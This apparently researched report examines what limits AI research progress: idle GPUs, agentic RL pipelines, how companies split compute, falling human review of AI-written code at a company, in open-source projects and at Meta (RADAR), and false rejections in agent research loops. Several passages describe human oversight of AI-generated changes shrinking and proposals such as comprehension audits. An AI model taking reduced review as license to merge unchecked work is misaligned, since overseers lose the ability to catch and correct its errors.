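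At Acme, the smallest jobs waited longest. These were evaluation jobs, which test partly trained models and usually needed fewer than four GPUs and less time than other jobs. They waited because Acme reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining, and researchers submitted evaluations in large batches that ran at low priority on the remaining GPUs. In one of the two clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of the jobs but used 0.8% of the GPU time. The delay mattered because researchers needed the results to adjust training while it was still running. Setting aside slightly more GPUs for evaluation might have removed most of the delay, yet a cluster-wide average would hardly have changed.

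The evaluation jobs also left chips idle for much of their allotted time. In a typical coding test, the chip sat idle for 29.5% of the job while software loaded the model and prepared the data, and for another 19.0% while ordinary processors checked the programs the model had written. By separating these steps and balancing the work across chips, the laboratory completed a set of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast without adding chips.

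Rules about who may use a chip can also create a queue. *DeepShare* (2026) reports on a university cluster of 219 chips, divided among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. People submitted jobs in bursts during the day, reached their group's limit and had to wait, while at night much of the cluster was idle. Average compute utilisation over a week was 19.8%. Companies can have similar problems. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of logs from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which had plenty of idle chips in total, but they were scattered across machines, lacked ordinary processors to go with them, were too far apart on the network, or had been reserved.

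Failure rates can overstate how much compute is wasted. Unsuccessful and stopped jobs used about 55% of the GPU time on Philly, and completed jobs used only 20% to 30% at Acme. But stopping a bad run early saves compute, and a long training run that crashes can usually restart from its last saved state. At Princeton, some people deliberately let jobs run until the time limit. The clearest losses at Acme came from faulty hardware and networks, which caused 11% of the failures but accounted for 82% of the GPU time used by failed jobs.

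None of these clusters closely resembles a leading AI company's in 2026. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved about 61% of the GPU time at Princeton, and the Philly and Acme logs predate research by agents. The records still show that a cluster can have a long queue and a lot of unused computing capacity at the same time, for several quite different reasons.

### Chips that wait for tools and graders

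Training an agent leaves GPUs idle in ways that rarely arise in ordinary pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a set of tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. An attempt to fix a bug, for example, alternates between running the model on a GPU and running tools, such as a test program, on CPUs. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) explains that a GPU handling one attempt at a time would be idle during every tool call, so training systems usually overlap many attempts. Each attempt needs its own working environment, however. *Sandman* (2026), which draws on 122 production training runs, notes that only a limited number of attempts can be in progress at once, and that an attempt waiting for its environment counts towards the limit. Slow environments can therefore reduce the number of attempts completed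 per hour.

Gao and colleagues timed each part of this process while training a small model on software tasks with 32 chips. When nothing went wrong, one round of attempts, grading and training took 366 seconds on average. The model's text generation took 54% of that time, training 23%, and starting the environments 15%. When environments failed to start on time, the average rose to 513 seconds. In one setup, four of the chips ran a separate model that graded the attempts, and those four chips were in use only 7.4% of the time.

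Gao and colleagues also describe a run on more than 3,000 chips at Alibaba, in which one group of chips generated attempts and another trained the model. The training chips spent up to 62% of a round waiting for enough finished attempts, so adding more of them would not have helped. Removing that wait could ideally have made the run 22% shorter. Rebalancing the two groups and changing how the system stored text it had already processed made the first 25 rounds 1.66 times as fast. In 7 of 60 rounds, environments were slow to start because of trouble downloading software over the network, which the engineers fixed by keeping copies closer to the machines.

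Better organisation can raise utilisation a great deal. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports that a system in which attempts and training did not wait for each other kept its chips 93.2% utilised, compared with 45.2% for a widely used alternative, although the individual calculations were no faster. Gao and colleagues found a drawback to this approach, which is that some attempts come from an older version of the model. Allowing older attempts shortened a round by a factor of up to 1.22, so the system completed more rounds per hour. But late in training, the model took longer to reach a given score, even when attempts could be just two versions old instead of one.

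### How companies divide their compute

AI companies use compute for experiments, for the final training runs that produce released models, and for inference, which means running models for customers and staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and training. Of that $5 billion, only around $0.5 billion went to final training runs. The other $4.5 billion or so went to experiments and development (R&D compute), including tests at various scales, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

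These figures are rough. The totals come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gave $2 billion for 2024. The cost of final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives about $1.2 billion.

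Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their compute spending before listing on the stock market. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and training compute (which they call "R&D compute") at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. They also warn that these are shares of money. Experiments tend to run at a lower MFU because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so final training probably accounts for a larger share of the arithmetic.

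In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The share for research and training had fallen since 2024, but spending on it had probably increased, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to separate Epoch AI estimates. A company with an even split could increase its compute for research and training by 20% by moving a fifth of its inference chips to that work. A shortage of R&D compute therefore results partly from the company's decision about how many customers to serve, and how well.

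Most public estimates don't separate the inference customers pay for from the inference a company's own research agents use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track both, along with pretraining, later training, evaluation and experiments. A rise in internal inference relative to external use could be a sign of automation. It would also mean that agents were competing for chips with the experiments they proposed. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of R&D spending that goes to compute, but note that this share could rise simply because a company used compute wastefully.

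None of these shares is enough on its own to identify the bottleneck. A company might spend most of its research budget on compute because more compute would bring many more improvements, or because its past experiments were expensive. Researchers try to distinguish between these cases by estimating how far labour can replace compute, using changes in both over time.

### Busy chips and the value of the next run

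Constantly busy chips suggest that compute may be the bottleneck, but they do not prove it. Researchers and agents with free access to a cluster will usually find something to run on it, so experiments of little value can fill any amount of spare capacity. More chips will bring results sooner if good experiments are waiting and nothing else holds them up.

Two hypothetical laboratories each complete 1,000 runs a month on a full cluster and adopt ten improvements. In the first, nobody can tell in advance which candidates are promising, and every run has a 1% chance of success. A cluster 10% larger would allow 100 more runs and bring one more improvement on average, also a 10% increase, so the marginal test gives a value of 1. The second laboratory can rank its candidates. Its best 500 runs produce nine of the improvements and the other 500 produce one. There, 100 more runs from lower down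 the list would bring at most 0.2 improvements on average, a 2% increase, so the value is 0.2 or less. The two clusters have the same utilisation and can have equally long queues.

Some evidence of low-value computing predates agents. Jeon and colleagues found that, among jobs on Philly with usable records, about 75% of the successful ones came within 0.1% of their lowest training error in the first 40% of their passes through the data. On average, 62% of a successful job's GPU time was spent on improving the error by that last 0.1%. The improvement may have been worth having in a finished product, but a researcher who only wanted to know which of two ideas was better could often have stopped earlier.

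A recent experiment with research agents shows the same problem more clearly. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and asked them to improve a small language model. Over 104 hours, the agents raised its average score on six tasks from about 16 to 66, roughly level with the developer's released version. Jobs held the chips for 93% of the available hours, and the chips were computing for about 75%. The agents worked for about 9% of the time and waited for their jobs for 87%. Chips were idle pending an agent's decision for less than 1% of GPU hours. The chips would clearly be the bottleneck by the active-period method that engineers use in factories.

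Zhou and colleagues say the clearest limit they observed was the agents' lack of varied ideas. Within an hour, all four agents had built their training data mainly from the same public collection. The agents later tried two alternative approaches but dropped each after one round of experiments, and they never compared two sources of data while keeping everything else the same. The campaign cost about $11,800 at market rental prices, of which the agents' inference was only 9%. The score reached about 60 after $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

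Even so, compute may still have been the bottleneck. Gains usually shrink as a score approaches the best that a small model can achieve, and those last six points brought the model level with the developer's version. With more chips, the agents might also have tested their alternatives for longer. To find out, Zhou and colleagues would have to repeat the campaign twice, once with more chips and once with a more varied team of agents, and compare the gains.

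A company could do something similar with its own queue by running a random sample of the jobs that just missed getting chips and counting how many led to adopted improvements. If hardly any did, a bigger cluster would mostly produce more failures. Sudden changes in chip supply, such as OpenAI's reallocation in summer 2026, can provide related evidence without a planned trial.

### Internal prices and bidding

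Where compute is free, its users wait for it instead of paying. At Princeton, 95% of jobs asked for a single chip, and Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that the two-day wait for several chips discouraged people from requesting more. Waiting is a poor way to allocate compute, because trivial and important experiments wait equally long unless somebody ranks them. If teams are charged an internal price in money or credits, each team has to decide whether a run is worth more than the other things it could buy.

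A company could auction its chip-hours every week, giving each team a budget that it could also spend on staff, agents or outside contractors. The company would accept the highest bids until the cluster was full, and charge every winning bidder the highest bid it refused. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues put the median price of renting a similar chip at $3.49 an hour in October 2026. If the internal price is $12 an hour, at least one team has a run waiting that it values at more than three times the rental cost, which suggests that the company should get more chips. If the internal price is $1, the cluster is just as full, but additional chips would run experiments that teams value at less than a third of the rental cost.

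The result depends on how the company sets up the budgets. If teams can spend their credits only on compute, the price helps rank experiments but doesn't show whether chips are worth more than reviewers. Credits that expire monthly encourage teams to bid on experiments they value little. A team with a generous budget can outbid one with better ideas, and a safety evaluation that mostly benefits other teams may attract too low a bid. Teams can also misjudge their own experiments, so a high price shows only that they expect more compute to be valuable.

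The outside rental market offers a cruder test of how much a company values extra compute. A company that could rent more chips at $3.49 an hour and decides against it presumably expects the next run to be worth less than the rental cost. But long contracts, security rules or a shortage of large connected clusters may prevent it from renting more.

Changes in an internal price may be more informative than its level. If teams could spend their credits on reviewers' time as well as compute, they might start offering more for an hour of review and less for a chip-hour while the cluster stayed full. That would be an early sign that the bottleneck had moved from testing to review.

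## Records of human and automated review

Nearly all organisations have timestamps for their pull requests, though few have an internal market that prices reviewers' time against chip-hours. Code-hosting software logs when each change arrived, when reviewers responded and when somebody merged or closed it, so anyone with access to the logs can calculate review latency. Changes in latency are harder to interpret, because a rise can have several causes and a fall may mean that reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

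### The parts of review latency

Suppose an agent submits a change at 9:00 on Monday. A reviewer opens it at 15:00 on Tuesday, reads for 40 minutes and asks for a correction. The agent sends a new version 20 minutes later. The reviewer returns to it at 11:00 on Wednesday, reads for 10 minutes and approves it. The latency is 50 hours and 10 minutes. The reviewer spent 50 minutes of that time reading, the agent spent 20 minutes revising, and the change waited for the reviewer for the other 49 hours.

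| Part of latency | What a rise may mean | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a first look | Reviewers have more work than they can start promptly, or the change has low priority | More reviewers, fewer submissions or a different order of work |
| Active reading | Changes are larger or harder to understand, or reviewers are taking more care | Smaller changes, clearer explanations or better review tools |
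| Rounds of revision | Submissions are worse, standards are unclear, or authors respond slowly | Checks before submission, or clearer standards |

Active reading takes up little of the total time a change spends in review, but it limits how many changes a reviewer can handle. A reviewer who reads for eight hours a day can complete 24 reviews if each takes 20 minutes, and about 19 if the average rises to 25. The extra five minutes add little to the latency of a single change, but they could overload a team already near capacity, and changes would then wait longer for a first look. Extra rounds of revision have a similar effect because each round needs more reading.

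Most logs don't record reading time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides a pull request's time into coding (from the first saved change to submission), pickup (from submission to the first human response) and review lead (from that response to merging or closure). Review lead therefore combines reading, revision and any further waiting. The paper equates the sum of the three with "lead time for changes", a standard measure from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery.

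Pickup time means little unless the first response comes from a person. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI reviewers typically respond within one to five minutes. If a company counted those responses, its pickup time would drop to a few minutes once it installed an AI reviewer, even if people took as long as before to respond.

Typical latency can also be short while difficult changes wait for weeks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. In the third period it compares, half of vLLM's merged changes took about a day or less, but a tenth took more than 16.8 days. For SGLang, half took 0.62 days or less and a tenth took more than 14.3 days. These figures exclude unmerged changes, which may have waited even longer.

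### Anthropic's statement and its automated reviewer

In June 2026, Anthropic said that human code review had become a new bottleneck, but it published no queue lengths or review times with the statement. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic reported in the same article that merged code per engineer had risen eightfold. However, it could mean that changes were waiting longer, that review took up more of engineers' days, or that more reviewers would have brought more improvements. Anthropic also says in the article that review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude generates. So it may have meant that review was slowing some work, not that it limited the whole research loop.

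At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective test, the company found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. The engineers who wrote that code had missed those bugs, so the tool can add to human checks.

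The test doesn't show whether the tool could replace human reviewers. Bugs that people caught in review never caused an incident, so the sample left them out, and the automated reviewer might miss many of them. The result also doesn't include false alarms, which matter a lot if engineers have little time for review. If they had to check 50 harmless warnings for every serious bug, at ten minutes each, they would spend more than eight hours on false alarms per bug.

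### A company that got faster by reviewing less

He and colleagues had much more detailed records from an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

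The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

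Latency rose at first, and by late 2025 the slowest tenth of merged changes took more than about 66 hours from first saved change to merge. This figure fell in early 2026 because the company sent fewer changes through careful human review. The share of merged changes that received it dropped from a peak of about 48% to 21%. Among changes on which a person had written a comment, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours at the peak and still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. A manager who followed only total latency might have wrongly concluded that the company had solved its review problem.

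Average review time can fall by nearly half even when careful reviews take longer, if fewer changes receive them. Suppose half of all changes get a careful review that takes 40 hours and the rest get a quick approval that takes 2 hours, for an average of 21 hours. If careful review then slows by 25%, to 50 hours, but only a fifth of changes receive it, the average falls to 11.6 hours.

He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the chief technology officer announced the goal, AI-written changes waited about 15% longer for a first human response and then about 20% longer for a decision. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so extra rework probably doesn't explain the delay. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand the changes or taken longer to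 come back to them.

Quality did not obviously fall as the process sped up. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

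They conclude that human attention became the bottleneck. But merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the company could approve changes without human review, so human review cannot have limited the number of merges for long. It may still have limited the number of useful improvements, if more careful reading would have prevented bad changes or made good ones better. Testing this would require comparing the later results of similar changes that received different amounts of review.

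### Less commentary in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 2,135 open-source AI code repositories from 224 organisations for signs of declining human attention. These organisations merged about 54,000 pull requests in the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents that the study can detect were in use, and about 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

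The study used three kinds of evidence to identify AI-written changes. Some tools add a signature to the code's history, such as an email address belonging to Claude or Cursor. Some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts. Others give their working copies of the code names that start with a recognisable prefix, such as "codex/" or "copilot/". Bodkin and colleagues checked samples of the pull requests they had identified by these names alone. They found further evidence of AI use for 95% of the "codex/" names and 98% of the "copilot/" names, but for only 49% of the "cursor/" names and 42% of the "claude/" names. People can also choose these names, but removing the doubtful cases hardly changed the total.

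By the second quarter of 2026, the study detected AI use in 17% of submitted pull requests. The true share is probably much higher, because many tools leave no trace and some projects erase it when they merge the code. The group without detected AI use therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts, which they call fleet operators, in a separate group. Each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. They describe these accounts as using automation tools but selected them by volume alone, without checking whether the code came from AI. In the table, a change counts as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The comment rates cover reviewed changes only.

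| Group | Measure | January 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | Share reviewed | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| No detected AI use | Comments per 1,000 lines | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | Share reviewed | none detected | 71% | 71% |
| Detected AI use | Comments per 1,000 lines | none detected | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | Share reviewed | 44% | 43% | 20% |
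| High-volume accounts | Comments per 1,000 lines | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The steep fall in reviews for high-volume accounts depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. Among 332 repositories active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% of changes from these accounts in June 2026, close to the 41% of October 2025. Much of the drop below 30% therefore seems to come from projects that were new or previously less active. The gap between changes with and without detected AI use also disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests.

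The decline in comments per line is more consistent, but part of it comes from changes getting larger. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026. Comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Together, these two shifts halved comments per line. In June 2026, changes with detected AI use received almost the same number of comments (1.11 each) but were larger, at about 770 lines.

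Fewer comments per line could mean that people were reading less carefully. It could also mean that authors had already used AI to fix the small mistakes reviewers used to point out, or that large changes contained more generated files that nobody needed to read. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, which seems about right.

The study doesn't report review latency, even in its appendix, although it recommends that companies track it. Its records therefore can't show whether review was delaying these projects. They do show that busy reviewers can keep a queue short by checking less, so low latency would be weak evidence that review wasn't causing delays.

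### How long agents' pull requests take

Several groups have measured how quickly open-source projects merge agents' work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the best-known dataset, AIDev, with 456,535 pull requests from five coding agents. A later release, described in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), has 932,791. Li and colleagues found that popular repositories accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, but reviewed and merged those from OpenAI's Codex faster. In one extreme case, a developer submitted 164 pull requests with agents in three days, compared with 176 without them in three years.

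Later studies of merge rates broadly agree. According to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), popular projects merged about 61% of the 11,048 agent-written pull requests they had decided on. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same authors' other work. A low merge rate can add to reviewers' load, since they may spend time on changes the project never adopts.

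The results on speed vary more. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' changes faster than people's in every quarter it studied, but the overall difference was negligible. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in 2,860 repositories. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight.

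The increase for agents happened at least partly because projects started checking the agents' work, so it does not by itself show a growing review bottleneck. Over the same months, the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from more than 50% to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's changes. The reverse happened at He and colleagues' company, where latency fell as human review became less common.

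The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, the author was the only person who took part in the discussion of 40.1% of agent changes, compared with 21.5% of other changes. They point out that someone who asks an agent for code and then checks it could count either as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Independent review is more common for agents' code than for people's under the first definition, and less common under the second. Bodkin and colleagues exclude the author, which may be one reason they found many more unreviewed AI changes in early 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an even higher estimate, that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review.

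These differences also help explain why agents' changes moved faster in open-source projects but slower at the company. In an open-source project, the person who runs the agent can often merge the result within minutes. The company study compared each author's AI-written changes with the same author's other work and adjusted for size, which partly accounts for some changes being quick and others difficult.

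Industry figures point towards longer reviews, but they need more caution. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time was 91% longer. If review time means the time a change is open for review, Little's law implies that these teams had nearly four times as many changes open for review at once (1.98 × 1.91 = 3.8). If it means time spent reading, the figures suggest a large increase in reviewers' work instead. The teams may also have differed in other ways, and a vendor may benefit from publicising a problem that customers pay to solve.

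He et al. argue that DORA's delivery measures assume that people write the code, even though DORA's 2025 report put the adoption of AI tools at 90%. A short lead time used to show that a team could write, check and release a change quickly. A team using agents can now achieve an equally short lead time by approving AI-written code without reading it.

### Whether AI reviewers remove the limit

The strongest evidence that AI can relieve a review bottleneck comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the share that reviewers handled within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that can approve and merge some changes without a human reviewer.

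RADAR first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code covered by financial-reporting rules. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. For human-written changes, the default rule admits only the safest 5%, while some trusted automated sources can use a threshold of 50%. Next, a language model reads the code. The change passes only if the model classifies every part as safe and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Changes that fail any check go to a person.

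The system had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study, and handled up to 25,000 a day. Meta later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Their median review time was 35% shorter than that of human-reviewed changes. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may have meant that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

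The low incident rate mostly can't be credited to the AI reviewer, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. To illustrate the risk model, Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, even without any review, unflagged changes would cause incidents at about a fourteenth of the rate of flagged ones. Still, the results suggest that Meta can let many routine changes skip human review without an obvious rise in incidents.

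It is less clear how much time this saves. Suppose an automated system approves 60% of a team's changes, but these are simple and used to take only 20% of the reviewers' reading time. The reviewers can then handle 25% more of the difficult changes (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). That would help an overloaded team, but much less than if the simple changes had taken 60% of the reading time.

RADAR can also postpone review until after merging. When a human-written change passes the first set of checks, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also passes stricter checks, the later review is not required. This shortens the time to merge, but the postponed reviews form a separate queue that a company would also have to monitor.

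The opposing argument is that AI reviewers move the bottleneck to trust and accountability. Someone still has to decide which changes can skip human review, notice when the rules stop working, and take responsibility for failures. Meta requires each automated source of this kind to have a 60-day record without incidents and limits how many changes it can merge per day. A new source has to build up that record first, however quickly an AI system can read its code.

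Bodkin and colleagues go further and argue that approval is meaningless unless the approver understands the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for selected pieces of research, without letting them use AI to answer. If those people didn't understand an important part of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. This would deliberately make human understanding a limit on the loop. No AI company has yet tried such audits.

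The case for removing human reviewers is strongest for routine changes that engineers can undo quickly, as Meta often can with a faulty change to a website. But a mistake in training data or an experiment's analysis may go unnoticed until after a large training run, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that correcting it can mean training the model again. For changes to data or analysis, the bottleneck may well be a shortage of people who can judge whether a result is trustworthy, even if an AI system checks the code in minutes.

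### Measuring speed and quality together

A company that wants to know whether review is limiting its progress should pair each measure of speed with a measure of what happened to the changes afterwards.

| Measure of speed | Measure of quality to pair with it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Latency for each kind of review | Share of changes that get each kind | Total latency falls while careful review slows down |
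| Changes approved per reviewer | Serious defects found later, per change | Approvals and defects both rise |
| Time to merge | Share that engineers later undo, reopen or repair | Faster merging leads to more rework |
| Length of the review queue | Share of changes that nobody has read | The queue shrinks as unread changes increase |

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week, and 4 turn out to be defective. If repairing each defect takes as much work as four ordinary changes, the team gains 96 sound changes and loses the equivalent of 16 to repairs, for a net gain of 80. It then speeds up review and merges 200 changes a week, of which 30 are defective. The team now gains 170 sound changes but loses the equivalent of 120 to repairs, so its net gain falls to 50 even though review is faster and merges have doubled.

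Counts of later defects can mislead too, because recent changes have had less time to cause trouble. A company should follow each month's changes for the same number of weeks before comparing them, and record how serious the defects are. He et al. warn that a growing number of pull requests can dilute the share that undo earlier work. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) uses reopened pull requests as another sign that review failed, but this measure will miss errors that nobody has noticed.

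An AI reviewer's speed is a poor guide to the quality of its reviews. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 25 automated tools on 50 pull requests and found no statistically significant link between time and quality. The tools' median times ranged from about one minute to 26 minutes. A company therefore needs to test review quality directly, for example by adding known bugs to a sample of changes and counting how many the AI reviewer finds.

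A company could also have people fully review a random sample of automatically approved changes. If it approves 10,000 changes a month this way and reviewers spend half an hour on each of 200, the sample takes 100 hours. Finding serious problems in four would suggest about 200 among all 10,000, though with such a small sample the true number could be much lower or higher. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about 25 hours for each serious problem found. The company could then compare this with the damage such problems usually cause to decide whether more human review would be worth the time.

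## Records of rejected and untried improvements

A company can check a random sample of the candidates it turned down, as it can with the changes it approved, to find false rejections, which are candidates that would have been real improvements. If there are many, the company could speed up its research without having better ideas. But records of rejected work are harder to find than records of merged code, because most people who publish their results leave out the failures.

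### Four piles

Candidate improvements go unadopted for different reasons, and a company that counts them all as "rejected" can't tell which stage to improve. It can learn more by sorting them into four groups.

| Pile | What it contains | What growth may point to | What else could make it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Candidates that did no better than the current version in a sound test | Poor ideas | Agents try more long shots because each attempt is cheap |
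| Inconclusive | Candidates whose tests were too short, small or noisy to tell | Too little test capacity | The easy gains are gone, and smaller ones are harder to detect |
| Unmerged | Good candidates that clashed with other work, were too complex or found no reviewer | Slow review or integration | Agents submit duplicates of work already adopted |
| Untried | Ideas that nobody has tested | Too little compute, or poor choice of direction | Agents can write down ideas at almost no cost |

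If a log marks changes only as "kept" or "discarded", readers can't tell which discarded changes were worse and which had inconclusive results. For example, if training measured 0.5% slower with a change, the change was worse if the test was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points, but the result is inconclusive if the test was accurate only to within 2 points. The log therefore needs to include the measured difference, its margin of error and the reason for stopping.

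### Karpathy's 700 experiments

The best-known recent example is *autoresearch* (2026), by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. It gives an agent the code for training a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the score measures how well the model predicts text held back from training, and the loop can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

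In March 2026, Karpathy left an agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a larger model about 11% faster to train. *Autoresearch* (2026) reports that training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. These times measure how long the model takes to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on the tests used by nanochat, Karpathy's training project.

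The yield was 20 out of 700, or 2.9%. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reports a higher yield for nanochat, with 29 changes kept from 276 experiments, or 10.5%. That may be an earlier count from the same run, in which case about nine changes the agent had kept were left off the final list. A yield is hard to interpret without knowing who decided which changes to keep, and when.

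The agent chose the 20 changes on a smaller model, so the speed-up on the larger one is good evidence that they helped as a group. The published totals give no information about the other 680. Some surely made the model worse, but others may have been small improvements that looked bad in a five-minute test.

### What noise does to a single test

Two training runs with identical code usually get slightly different scores, because the model starts from random values. A loop that keeps every change that sets a new best score will therefore keep some by luck. Suppose no change has any effect. The first experiment has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the next has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. Over 700 experiments these chances add up to about six, so the loop would keep about six useless changes on average.

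Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, tested three agents with an evaluator that returned random scores around a fixed value, with a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the agent did. None of them worked out that the evaluator was broken. GPT-5.5 noticed that the scores were sensitive to chance, but responded by trying different random starting values. Each run had time for about fifty experiments, and the best of fifty such scores would on average be about 0.045 better than the fixed value, which an agent could easily mistake for progress.

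Noise also makes the winners look better than they are, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If the real effects of candidates follow a normal distribution around zero, then

expected real gain = measured gain × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *σ*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the real effects and *σ* is the standard deviation of the test's error. With *s* at 0.5 percentage points and *σ* at 1, a measured gain of 2% corresponds to an expected real gain of only 0.4%. If the 2% were the average of four runs, *σ* would fall to 0.5 and the expected gain would be 1%.

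The same noise causes false rejections. With an error of 1 point, a single test of a candidate with a real gain of 0.5% will show no gain 31% of the time. A laboratory that requires a measured gain of at least 1% will adopt fewer useless changes but will miss this candidate 69% of the time. More runs per candidate would reduce both kinds of mistake but would also use more test capacity.

### Retesting a random sample

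A laboratory can estimate how many improvements it has missed by testing a random sample of rejected candidates, each several times, against the version that was current when that candidate was rejected. It should decide beforehand what counts as a real gain.

Suppose a laboratory tries 700 candidates and keeps 20, the same totals as Karpathy's. It then retests 100 of the 680 rejects and finds that 4 are real gains. That suggests it missed about 27 real gains (4% of 680), more than it kept. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 68.

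The retest is also sometimes wrong. If it passes 2% of useless changes and 80% of real gains, the estimated share of real gains is (4% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 2.6%, or about 17 candidates. When real gains are rare, even a small rate of false passes can account for much of what an audit finds.

Sampling near misses more heavily can make the audit more efficient, but the laboratory has to weight the results by group size. If it rejected 180 near misses and 500 clear failures, retests 50 of each, and finds 3 real gains among the near misses and 1 among the clear failures, applying each group's rate to its total gives an estimate of about 11 + 10 = 21 real gains. Applying the overall 4% rate to all 680 rejects would give 27.

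Even a laboratory that finds many false rejections may gain more from testing new candidates than from retesting all its rejects. Retesting 100 rejects five times each takes 500 runs and recovers four gains. At the original yield, 500 new candidates would bring about 14. Retesting becomes the better use of the chips only if the yield from new candidates falls a long way or if the rejected candidates were worth much more.

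Retests will also miss some false rejections because they repeat the original mistake. For example, a change that helps only in long training runs will fail a five-minute test every time.

### A leaderboard without the failures

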